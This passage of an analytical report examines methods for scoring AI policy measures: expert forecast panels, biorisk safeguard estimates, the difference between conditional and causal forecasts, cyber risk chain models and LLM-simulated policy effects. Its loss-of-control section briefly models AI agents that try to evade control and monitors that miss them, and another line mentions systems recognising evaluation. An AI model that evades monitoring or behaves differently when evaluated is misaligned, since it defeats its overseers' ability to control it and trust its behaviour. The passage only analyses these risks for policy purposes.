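RAND's Delphi panel judged categories of legal measures without estimating any risk, while Saeri and colleagues' panel estimated risks without judging any particular measure. Saeri and colleagues asked about "pragmatic mitigations" as a single bundle and didn't specify what it contained. They kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different packages. One expert may have pictured mandatory audits and another better security at AI companies, so the estimates don't show how much of the 10-point fall for dangerous capabilities is due to audits, licensing or export controls.

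The description also calls the efforts cost-effective, so the experts had to assume that a measure was worth its cost, which is part of what an improvement score is supposed to show. The study didn't ask them about the costs, side effects or feasibility of any measure.

The probabilities are averages of personal judgments. A figure of 21.5% is not an observed frequency, since there have been no comparable situations to count. A few extreme answers can also shift an average considerably. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the average is 14%, although none of them gave that answer. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the distortion would be largest there.

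The panel may be skewed toward concern about AI risks. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Others volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do. Subject experts also often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled generalist forecasters do.

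Forecasts from a different panel suggest how large the gap might be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave no more than a one-in-four chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. That threshold is far lower than the Delphi study's for deaths and about the same for financial damage, and it covers every kind of AI harm. Yet the Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone almost as high.

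Different definitions probably explain part of the difference. The Institute asked about an event, while some Delphi experts added up slow losses. PPC Land quotes one who reasoned that a year's unemployment for 200 graphic designers would already count as substantial harm. Losses added up this way could reach $100 billion over five years much more easily than a single disaster could.

These problems affect the estimated levels of risk more than the estimated falls. Different experts rated different risks, and some groups were more pessimistic than others, which makes levels hard to compare across risks. Each fall compares the same experts' forecasts with and without the measure. If environmental specialists gave probabilities that were all twice as high as they should be, the level and the fall would both be too high, but the proportion of risk removed by the measure would still be right.

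The falls can't be added up either. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions that the categories overlap and against combining the probabilities into one figure. The lowest forecast under pragmatic mitigations is 5%. If the 24 risks were independent, a 5% chance of each would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If they all described the same few disasters, the chance of at least one could be as low as 12%, the highest single forecast. An AI-designed biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a safeguard that prevented it would lower both figures. Adding the falls of 10 and 9 points would count that safeguard twice.

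In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham reports that Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, said the results identify what experts think is "worth paying attention to now". A rough ordering of risks is enough for that purpose, but a decision on a particular bill needs forecasts about that bill or something similar.

### Forecasts for a named package of safeguards

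The 2025 biorisk study by the Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to comparing risk with and without a measure, because it names the measures. Its participants estimated the epidemic risk for 2028 in thirteen scenarios in which AI reached some capability in early 2026. In one scenario, based on a virology troubleshooting test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and some other capabilities produced similar increases.

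For the safeguards, the researchers asked participants to assume that AI had already enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize live influenza virus, and then to estimate the risk with safeguards in place. These included protection against jailbreaking, screening by DNA suppliers, and a rule that frontier models stay proprietary, so developers could not publish the files needed to run them. In the 50% scenario, all the safeguards together lowered the median expert's risk estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%.

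The improvement is therefore 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%, and not a change from the overall forecast of 0.3%. The abstract of the Forecasting Research Institute's study mentions a rise to 1.5% and then a fall to 0.4%, but subtracting these figures would wrongly credit the safeguards with 1.1 points, because the 1.5% belongs to the virology test and the 0.4% to the influenza scenario.

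Even the 0.85-point value of the safeguards applies only if AI has given half of non-experts this ability. A legislator voting before anyone knew whether that would happen should multiply it by the probability that it does. The study's medians put a rough ceiling on that probability. A forecaster who held all the median views would put the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk with the capability at 1.25%. She could think the capability at most 24% likely, because 24% of 1.25% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. If the safeguards help only when the capability exists, they are worth at most about 0.2 points to her.

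This is a rough check, since a group's median forecasts don't have to be consistent with each other, as one person's beliefs should be. It also ignores the possibility that her overall forecast already allows for someone adopting the safeguards. But the calculation is easy to update. When evidence about AI's abilities arrives, the analyst can change the probability of the capability and leave the rest alone. Each 10 points added to that probability adds 0.085 points to the expected value of the safeguards.

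### Checking forecasters against a laboratory trial

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2028, and a single year's outcome will reveal little about its accuracy. If no epidemic occurs, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will both look reasonable. Parry and colleagues therefore tested forecasters on results they could check, those of the trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks.

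| | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Gain from AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The superforecasters' estimate for the group without AI was close, while the virologists' was very far off. But the gap between the virologists' two medians, 10 points, was nearly as accurate as the superforecasters' gap of 8 points. Forecasters who badly misjudge how often novices succeed may still be about as good as others at judging how much AI helps them. An improvement score requires an estimate of how much AI helps, and deciding whether the danger justifies any action at all also requires an estimate of how often novices succeed.

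These comparisons between groups are noisy. Parry and colleagues had only 17 virologists, and the groups kept the same order in just over three quarters of resamples of the data. The differences weren't statistically significant at the usual threshold. The trial was also small. Its percentages work out to about five successful novices without AI and four with it, so a small benefit can't be ruled out, though a 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes.

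Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave their estimates again, after seeing the results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best began with lower estimates than the rest, and their median also fell, from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Before the results came out, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. For a forecaster at the top of that range, safeguards that halved the risk would lower it by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.0025 points for one at the bottom. The two could agree about how well the safeguards work and still disagree about whether to pay for them. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the forecasters reached agreement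 partly by reading each other's answers.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the results of a future trial would imply for outbreak risk. The median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with AI. The second figure is almost the same as the 1.25% that the 2025 study's experts gave for a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. The conditions are similar but not identical, so the match may be partly luck, but it is somewhat reassuring that two panels gave similar estimates for the same kind of risk.

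The virology test produced no such match. By the time Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters, AI had already reached the score that the 2025 experts associated with a 1.5% risk, yet the median forecast was still 0.3%. The forecasts may differ because the two panels contained different people. Or the 2025 experts may have taken a high test score as a sign that AI would also help novices in a laboratory, which the trial did not find for mid-2025 models. In that case, an analyst who raised the baseline to 1.5% as soon as a model passed the test would have overstated the benefit of every safeguard measured against it. For setting a baseline, forecasts tied to a practical ability seem safer than forecasts tied to a benchmark.

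### The AI Pathways workshop

In an earlier exercise in 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought about 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI and policy to a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause in AI development to human extinction. The participants identified the developments that would push the world toward each one, then forecast how US policies and cooperation between AI companies might affect them.

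One feared development was recursive self-improvement, in which AI agents make themselves steadily more capable by rewriting the software that surrounds their language model. Workshop participants considered a rule to stop models from calling themselves through their API, the interface that programs use to send them requests. The median forecast was a 90% chance of this kind of self-improvement without API restrictions and 67% with them. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and Metaculus advised against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

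The restrictions appear to lower the chance of self-improvement by 23 percentage points. Participants gave them a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. If the 23-point effect were real, a campaign that raised the chance of adoption from 7% to 17% would lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points. Metaculus similarly concluded that raising the chance of such a rule could have a high impact for anyone worried about self-improving agents.

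The workshop's other forecasts cast doubt on that reading. Participants also forecast a 60% chance of self-improvement if the United States adopted both the API restrictions and a ban on openly releasing the most powerful language models, and they put the chance of both policies by 2027 at 5%. By their forecasts, then, the ban is also in place in five of every seven futures with API restrictions. If the chance of self-improvement is 60% in those five and 67% across all seven, it must be about 85% in the two with API restrictions alone.

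On those numbers, the restrictions alone lower the chance by about 5 points, and the other 18 points appear because futures with restrictions usually also include the ban. The 85% estimate comes from small groups' rounded medians, and a change of half a point in either adoption figure would change it a lot. Whatever the exact figure, forecasters who imagine a government that has adopted one measure may be imagining one that has adopted several.

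### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome in the futures where a measure exists, while a causal estimate gives how much adopting the measure would change the outcome if everything leading up to the decision stayed the same. The two differ whenever the futures with the measure would have been unusual even without it.

In the API example, that difference makes the measure look better than it is, but it can also make a measure look worse, because governments often act after something has gone wrong. Workshop participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 10%, but at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. They repeatedly said this was because a warning event could win support for policies that had seemed politically impossible. "Moderate catastrophe" loosely meant any disaster that led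 a senior official from one of five major powers to state concern publicly.

Suppose, for illustration, that such a disaster has a 50% chance of happening. Of 100 possible futures, 50 contain a disaster, and governments adopt limits afterward in 15 of those. They also adopt limits in five of the 50 futures without a disaster. Limits therefore exist in 20 futures, and 15 of those, or 75%, contain a disaster. Of the 80 futures without limits, 35, or 44%, contain one. Limits have no effect on disasters in this example, because they come afterward, but someone who compared only the two percentages might conclude that limits make disasters more likely.

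The same problem can hide the benefits of a measure that works. Suppose half of all futures are dangerous and half are mild. Without limits on computing power, the chance of a catastrophe later this century is 20% in dangerous futures and 2% in mild ones. Limits would halve the chance in both. As in the workshop's forecast, governments adopt limits in 30% of dangerous futures and 10% of mild ones.

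| | Chance of catastrophe without limits | Chance of catastrophe with limits | Apparent or real fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous futures | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Mild futures | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Causal estimate: the same futures without and with limits | 11% | 5.5% | 5.5 points |
| Conditional forecasts: futures where governments chose each course | 9.9% | 7.8% | 2.1 points |

The limits reduce risk by 5.5 percentage points, but subtracting accurate conditional forecasts gives a reduction of only 2.1 points. This is because three quarters of the futures with limits are dangerous, which keeps their catastrophe rate fairly high. If governments adopted limits in 60% of dangerous futures instead of 30%, the conditional forecasts would be 7.5% without limits and 8.7% with them, so the limits would appear to increase risk even though they halve it.

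More forecasters or more skilled ones would not remove this error, because the forecasts in the example are already correct for the question asked. The error comes from using them to decide how to vote.

Either bias could affect the Delphi. One expert might think that a world making pragmatic and cost-effective efforts has unusually competent governments, and so estimate a lower risk. Another might assume that governments would make these efforts only after a serious accident, and estimate a higher risk. In the biorisk study, the researchers removed one source of bias by fixing what AI could do before introducing the safeguards. Forecasters therefore couldn't treat the safeguards as a sign that AI had become dangerous, but they could still have treated a legal screening requirement as a sign of capable governments.

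### Forecasts by speed of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026 asked about catastrophic risk under different speeds of AI progress rather than under different policies. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

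For a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, the median expert gave these probabilities:

| By | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 8-point gap by 2100 shows how much the speed of progress matters to the experts' view of the danger. Treating it as the value of a pause or of limits on computing power would repeat the mistake of the previous example. If progress were slow because the technology turned out to be difficult, it would be slow for everyone. If a treaty held it back, some developers might be breaking the treaty in secret, and others might be ready to catch up quickly when it ended. On the other hand, a world able to enforce such a treaty might be better at managing AI in general. A forecast of what a particular treaty would achieve therefore has to start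 from that treaty.

One of the panel's forecasts helps with the baseline. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. If the forecast is right, an analyst assessing a proposed law that would only bring in the same restrictions should allow for an even chance that they would have come by 2030 without it.

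The forecasters' reasons show how people link policy to danger. Those who expected early restrictions took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected later restrictions argued that companies' own restraint would substitute for government action. The first view implies that restrictions are most likely in dangerous futures, while the second implies that they are most likely in futures where companies have stopped being careful, which may also be dangerous. Either way, an outcome forecast that simply assumes restrictions would have the same bias as the example with limits.

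On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction under the survey's rules because Anthropic had already released both models.

### Questions that reduce the problem

Researchers can't eliminate the difference between conditional and causal forecasts, but they can make it much smaller by changing the questions.

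The most direct change is to specify how the measure comes about, so that forecasters can't infer anything about the state of the world from its adoption. For example, a researcher could ask forecasters to imagine that a named bill reaches a final vote on a given date and passes by one vote, and then that it fails by one vote. Both scenarios have the same history, AI models and legislature up to the vote, so any difference between the forecasts should come from the bill. Having a lottery decide the outcome would isolate the bill's effect even better, though some forecasters might find that hard to take seriously.

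A law that barely passes may get weaker enforcement or face early repeal, so forecasts about a close vote might not apply to a law with broad support. Researchers can describe enforcement in the question or ask forecasters to estimate it separately. They also need to say what happens after a bill fails. If forecasters may assume that a similar bill passes a year later, the difference between their forecasts with and without the bill reflects the chance of later adoption. If the question rules this out, the baseline is permanent inaction.

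Forecasting the effects of a package of measures requires a separate forecast for each combination. Two measures give four combinations: neither, each alone, and both. The AI Pathways workshop merged the first three into a single "one or none" category, so the effect of API restrictions alone has to be inferred from other answers. Five measures would give 32 combinations, too many for one person to forecast, but researchers could randomly divide them among a large panel.

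Showing half the panel only one path and half only the other would also remove any pressure to show an improvement. An expert who sees business as usual beside pragmatic mitigations knows that the second number is supposed to be lower. In the Delphi, the fall in severity was statistically significant for all 24 risks, and some of that consistency may come from the layout of the survey. However, splitting the panel would make the results less precise, because researchers could no longer compare each expert's own two answers. With a 200-fold spread among forecasters, they would need a very large panel to detect a modest effect.

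When each expert gives both forecasts, researchers should publish the individual differences. Suppose three experts put a risk at 1%, 5% and 6% without a measure, and at 1%, 2% and 5% respectively with it. The median forecast falls by 3 percentage points, from 5% to 2%. But the individual falls are 0, 3 and 1 points, so the median individual fall is only 1 point.

Asking forecasters for a few extra numbers can expose answers that don't fit together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will enable half of non-experts to make influenza, a 1.25% risk of an epidemic if it does and a 0.2% risk if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should be 0.2 × 1.25% + 0.8 × 0.2%, or 0.41%. If she has said 0.3%, the researcher can show her the mismatch, which wouldn't be visible without the 20%, and ask which number she wants to change.

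Finally, researchers can break a forecast into steps, at least one of which an experiment can test. A forecaster would first estimate how much a safeguard lowers the share of novices who succeed at laboratory tasks with AI's help, and then how much a lower success rate reduces the risk of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues' questions already cover the second step. Going by the median answers, a safeguard that lowered novices' success rate with AI from 25% to 5% would cut the yearly risk from 0.7% to 0.3%. A trial could test the first step by giving some novices models with safeguards and others the same models without them. Forecasters would still have to use judgment to link laboratory skill to an epidemic.

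## Risk models and simulated policies

A quantitative risk model splits a forecast into the steps that lead from a capable AI system to harm. The analyst asks experts how many people would try to cause a disaster, how often they would try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success would do, rather than asking for the overall chance of a disaster. Multiplying the answers gives the expected harm per year. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first did something like this on a large scale in a 1975 study of reactor accidents.

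The table applies the idea to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. All the figures are invented.

| Link in the chain | Without AI | With AI, no new measure |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attacks per group per year | 50 | 80 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then spreading undetected | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of then forcing a payment | 50% | 50% |
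| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.25 million |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $300 million |

The marginal risk, the part that AI adds, is $250 million a year. No single link rises by more than 60%, but the damage rises sixfold because the increases multiply. An expert asked for one overall guess could easily miss this effect.

### Building the chain

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for producing such numbers. The team, mostly from SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the company safety frameworks, developed it on cyberattacks.

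They begin by choosing scenarios from 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack method, keeping those that are plausible, common in past incidents or especially open to help from AI. They then break each scenario into links like those in the table. Using more links makes each estimate easier and shows where an attack is most likely to fail. But if experts picture different kinds of attack when estimating the links, the combined result may not describe any attack that could really happen.

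The third step is the baseline, which assumes attackers make little or no use of AI. It draws on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasoning. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one expert.

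Next they look for a measurable sign of what an AI model can do, mostly using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Trials that compare people with and without AI would be better evidence, but they cost far more and go out of date with each new model.

Experts then connect the benchmark to the chain. They imagine a model that reliably solves every task up to a certain difficulty and fails at most harder ones, and estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with it. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. As in a Delphi study, they discuss their first answers and may revise them. An analyst can then use these estimates to infer the risk from a new model's benchmark score without reconvening the panel. But one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from the few people who understand both AI and cybercrime.

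Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each link from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together. The resulting spread of outcomes gives, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds a given sum. Each draw uses only one expert's ranges, so an expert's pessimism about break-ins is combined only with that expert's other estimates.

The team applied the method to several types of cyberattack in a companion paper. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI increased the risk across them, in some scenarios by making attackers more skilled and in others mainly by letting them attack more often or by bringing in new attackers.

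### Why loss of control has no baseline without AI

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against the people who are supposed to control it. Murray and colleagues mention in passing that such scenarios have no baseline, probably because without AI there is no system to lose control of. Every link that counts AI systems or their actions would then be zero, so AI adds all of the risk, and there are no historical frequencies to start from.

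A policy can be scored against a no-intervention baseline, which is a world that has the AI but not the measure. Suppose a risk model combines the number of AI agents with access to sensitive systems, the share that try to evade control, the chance that monitoring misses them, and the harm that follows. A rule requiring better monitoring would lower the chance of a miss, and its improvement score would be the resulting fall in expected harm. These quantities are hard to estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that cybersecurity has a public catalog of the steps attackers take, but loss of control has no equivalent.

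Even for cyberattacks, the baseline without AI is becoming harder to observe. As criminals build AI into their work in ways outsiders can't see, researchers will have fewer attacks that they can be sure didn't involve it. Jackson and colleagues expect that measuring AI's contribution may eventually require trials with recruited participants. This is a smaller problem for scoring policy, because a business-as-usual forecast should start from current attacks, however much AI they involve.

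### Which link a measure changes, and by how much

Marginal risk compares the two columns of the ransomware table. An improvement score needs a third column, showing the chain with AI and with the measure. To fill it in, the analyst has to say which link the measure changes and by how much. Here are three invented examples:

| Measure | Link it changes | Damage with the measure | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
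| Identity checks on users of powerful models | Groups fall from 30 to 25 | $250 million | $50 million |
| Stronger safeguards in the models | Chance of spreading undetected falls from 40% to 30% | $225 million | $75 million |
| A duty on companies to keep secure backups | Chance of forcing a payment falls from 50% to 25% | $150 million | $150 million |

The backup rule has the largest effect, although it doesn't regulate AI. It would also halve the damage in a world without AI, from $50 million to $25 million. An analyst who measured only the fall in marginal risk would therefore credit the rule with a $125 million reduction in damage and leave out the other $25 million.

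Because the links in the chain are multiplied together, cutting any one of them by a quarter cuts the damage by a quarter, whether it is the largest or the smallest number. A measure's value therefore depends on how large a proportional cut it can achieve, and at what cost.

That changes when attackers have several ways to complete a step. Suppose they can get into a network by tricking an employee, which works 40% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 30% of the time. If they try both and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. A measure that halves the success rate of tricking employees lowers this to 44%, only about a quarter less. The benefit would be smaller still if attackers put more effort into finding flaws.

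Links can also affect each other in ways that make a measure more effective. If stronger safeguards make attacks less profitable, some groups may give up. If three of the 30 did, the safeguards would save about $98 million instead of $75 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet capture this connection between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Adding such connections quickly becomes laborious. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five quantities has ten possible pairs to consider, and a model with ten quantities has 45.

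The hardest number to find is how much a law would change the links. Murray and colleagues' experts estimate how the links respond to AI's abilities. An analyst would need further estimates of how the links respond to a law, from a trial or from experts who know how companies comply with rules and how criminals get around them.

### Marginal risk in company thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) provides one part of the connection between rules and harm. It adapts Murray and colleagues' approach to compare the levels of danger at which AI companies promise extra safeguards, and includes a multiplier for how a company releases its model. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public online service and below 1 for access limited to approved users. It may be above 1 for a model that anyone can download, because people can remove its safety features.

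A rule on who may use a model would change that multiplier. In the ransomware example, AI adds $250 million of damage. If restricting access lowered the multiplier from 1 to 0.4, the added damage would fall to $100 million, so the rule would prevent $150 million of damage. If enough of the excluded attackers switched to another company's comparable model that half of the prevented damage returned, the rule would prevent only $75 million. The researchers present their own multipliers as illustrations, not measurements.

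The value they calculate for a measure also depends heavily on the starting level of harm. They use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported losses of only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. If AI would raise the damage by 10% and a measure would prevent a tenth of that increase, the measure is worth $5 billion a year on the global estimate and $166 million on the reported losses. Most victims never report to the FBI, so the larger figure is probably the better guide for a worldwide agreement. Assessing a purely American law would require an estimate of American losses.

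Of the company policies that Anterola and colleagues compared, only Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gave a reference point for its cyber threshold, harm "without generative AI". OpenAI's 2025 thresholds described what a model can do, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. Comparing against DeepMind's reference point would measure the harm that generative AI adds overall, but not what one company would achieve by holding back its model while its competitors released theirs.

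For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold. Expert panels' forecasts of epidemic risk are still the main source of numbers there.

### Checking a model of events that haven't happened

Analysts can check a flood model against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes because none has occurred. Researchers can still test individual links in a risk model's chain of events, for instance by comparing a prediction with the result of a laboratory trial.

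Murray and colleagues also make at least one prediction that others can check. Their model of one class of criminal group predicts that ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially once AI models approach perfect scores on BountyBench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Security companies should be able to see a rise of that size. If they didn't, there would be good reason to revise the model. A rise would be weaker evidence for the model, because attacks, defenses and AI models are all changing at once.

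A model can be wrong about total damage and still be useful for choosing between measures. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models with very different damage estimates may agree that one intervention is better than another, and that this agreement may matter more than accuracy about the total. But agreeing on the ranking doesn't show whether a measure is worth its cost, because that depends on the total damage.

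Even the ranking of measures can be wrong when the models share the same gaps. Each model covers a few chosen scenarios, so the workshop participants thought that many current models in effect give a lower bound on risk. A measure that works against many kinds of attack gets credit only for those in the model, so it can rank too low against a narrow measure aimed at a modeled scenario. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modeling those events separately. Otherwise, a measure designed to prevent a rare disaster could rank below one that prevents ordinary fraud.

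Experts' time is also scarce, so Murray and colleagues tested whether a language model could stand in for them. They asked one to answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists, each with its own background and way of working, and averaged the answers. Its estimates moved in sensible directions when the researchers changed the attackers' skill or the strength of the defenses, and its trends closely matched those of one of two human groups. But it tended to expect less help for attackers than the human experts expected when the model providing the help had mastered Cybench, a benchmark made up only of hacking-competition puzzles. Jackson and colleagues see a circularity in using AI to judge the risks of AI, which could become more serious if future systems recognize when people are evaluating them.

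### Rewriting stories as if a law were in force

A language model can also estimate a policy's effect directly, without any chain. The media simulation by Barnett and colleagues does this by rewriting stories about AI harms, and it searches for good packages of measures under different weights. All its estimates of harm reduction depend on how the rewriting works.

The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini for the rewriting and told it not to resolve the harm in the story or comment on whether the new laws had worked. The same model then scored the result by playing five judges, including a venture capitalist, a worried parent and a professor. For the three harms in the study, its scores for the number of people affected correlated with average human ratings at 0.71, slightly lower than for severity.

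In this method, the model's output determines the law's effect. In one story, a news app shows a headline claiming that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight, and a laborer considers trying it. The researchers publish a version rewritten under eight measures, which include fact-checking all news stories and citing sources in AI output. The headline still appears, now labeled as written with AI help but still without proper sources. The model evidently generated a story in which publishers complied badly. That may be realistic, but the researchers didn't estimate compliance or vary it.

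Another story is about Jenna, a journalist who has lost her job to AI. In the version with two measures that limit AI in news and strengthen its human element, the newspaper is warmer and its readers are happier, but Jenna has not returned to the newsroom. A lower severity score for this version could partly reflect its gentler prose. The judges' instructions also assume that subtle or ignored disclosures are weak protection, which puts labeling rules at a disadvantage from the start.

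Barnett and colleagues argue that if the model favors its own writing, the bias would raise every package's score without changing the ranking. That is reasonable for choosing among packages, but the bias would still exaggerate the gain over doing nothing. A useful control would be to rewrite each story under an irrelevant law and subtract any resulting fall in severity. In a separate check, two Claude models gave consistently lower scores than o3-mini, but the fall in severity from original to rewritten story didn't differ significantly between judges. The fall in severity therefore seems less sensitive to the choice of judge than the scores themselves.

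### How the chosen measures change with the weights

The weights affected which measures the search chose and how many. With equal weights on harm, cost and public support, it chose a single measure against political manipulation, requiring technology companies to disclose how they collect and use data. This was the public's favorite and had a moderate cost. When only harm counted, one package against sensationalism contained 12 of the 26 available measures. The researchers had judged four of the 12 unworkable, including a law against using AI to misrepresent facts. In the runs that gave cost no weight, two thirds of the chosen packages included at least one unworkable measure.

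When public support got half the weight, and harm and cost a quarter each, the resulting packages had about two measures and reduced severity the least, by an average of 1.19 points on the five-point scale. If the scores are right, putting public support first makes the reduction about a quarter smaller than when harm gets half the weight.

The measures selected also depended on the harm. Strengthening the human element in journalism appeared in half of the packages against unemployment but in only 19% of those against political manipulation. When the researchers combined the stories about all three harms and weighted everything equally, the search selected about eight of 62 measures, mostly from the list for political manipulation and hardly any from the list for unemployment. A government that used such a search for AI risks in general could likewise end up with little protection against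 a harm that needs specialized measures.

Each run took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180. The researchers made 14 runs for each harm, so the main set of 42 runs cost about $2,500 to $7,600. This is far cheaper than a field trial, and a ministry could afford to repeat the runs with its own measures and weights.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses a language model for the weighting as well. The model plays both the experts who design paths for Germany's energy transition and the stakeholders who weigh the criteria and choose a path. Barnett and colleagues took their measures and support ratings from real people, and they oppose using AI to simulate public opinion as a substitute.

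### Testing language models on real policies

The accuracy of a simulated policy depends on how well the model predicts cause and effect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested this on 40 real policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had already measured. In 14 cases the models answered a yes-or-no question about the effect, and in the other 26 they classified the policy as having increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. The study ran four models ten times on each case with each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials.

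Overall, 79.6% of the answers were right. The yes-or-no questions were almost too easy, at 98.7%, and accuracy on the three-way questions was 69.3%, where guessing would score about 33%. GPT-5.2 did best with 96.3% over all the questions, and GPT-4.1 did worst with 67.6%. The choice of prompt mattered even more:

| Prompt | All questions | Three-way questions |
|---|---|---|
| List causes and confounding factors in a set format | 96.1% | 94.0% |
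| Think step by step | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Plain question | 80.8% | 72.0% |
| Answer as an experienced econometrician | 68.6% | 53.3% |
| Question plus an invented expert consensus that the policy had no effect | 57.1% | 34.2% |

In He's test, the econometrician prompt made the models too cautious, and 65% of their errors were answers of "no significant change". The same could happen in both kinds of simulation, because Murray and colleagues and Barnett and colleagues also had their models speak as invented experts. They may have avoided the problem, since both used fuller instructions and Murray and colleagues also made their model reason in stages. The result for the invented consensus is a clearer warning that if a ministry describes its own expectations in the prompt, the model may simply repeat them.

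He believes that models go wrong mainly when the truth is counterintuitive. For example, only 39% of answers were right about a very well-known study in which daycare centers fined parents for collecting their children late, and lateness increased. Step-by-step reasoning helped less on counterintuitive three-way questions (14 points) than on obvious ones (27 points). But overall accuracy on the two kinds of three-way question was nearly the same, at 69.0% and 68.2%. Three human raters also agreed only modestly on which findings were counterintuitive, so the pattern is less clear than He's title implies.

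Taking the majority answer from ten tries raised accuracy on the counterintuitive three-way questions only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models kept making the same mistakes. Running a policy simulation many times would similarly make its results steadier but not necessarily more accurate.

Newer models have since replaced the four that He tested in May 2026, and they may do better. But the test was also easier than forecasting the effects of an AI law. The studies He chose were prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data, whereas no study yet exists of the effects of a licensing regime for frontier AI. The models also had to give only the direction of each effect, but an improvement score requires its size. A harder test would have models estimate the size of policy effects that researchers measured after the models' training data ended.

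## Economic models and the choice of discount rate

A risk model can give the expected harm in each year with and without a measure. A discount factor then combines those years into one improvement score. It depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later gains lose weight. At a rate of r, a gain t years away counts 1/(1 + r)ᵗ as much as an immediate one. The rate also matters in the few economic models that compare intervention on AI with none, because most of what AI might provide or destroy lies in the future.

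### Three reasons to discount

Many people prefer good things to come sooner, which economists call pure time preference. A government that adopts this preference gives less weight to the welfare of people in 2100 than to that of people today, even if both groups are equally rich.

Expected growth in wealth is a separate reason for discounting. An extra £100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so it will do less for people in 2060 if they are richer than people today. This argument applies to money and whatever money buys, but it is a weak reason to discount a life saved, which is worth no less to someone with a higher income.

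Events can also make a gain irrelevant. A new railway station is useless if a flood destroys the town it serves, and a safety rule for one kind of AI system is useless once nobody runs that kind.

The Ramsey formula, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, combines time preference with growth. The UK Treasury's version adds an allowance for risk:

r = d + μg + L

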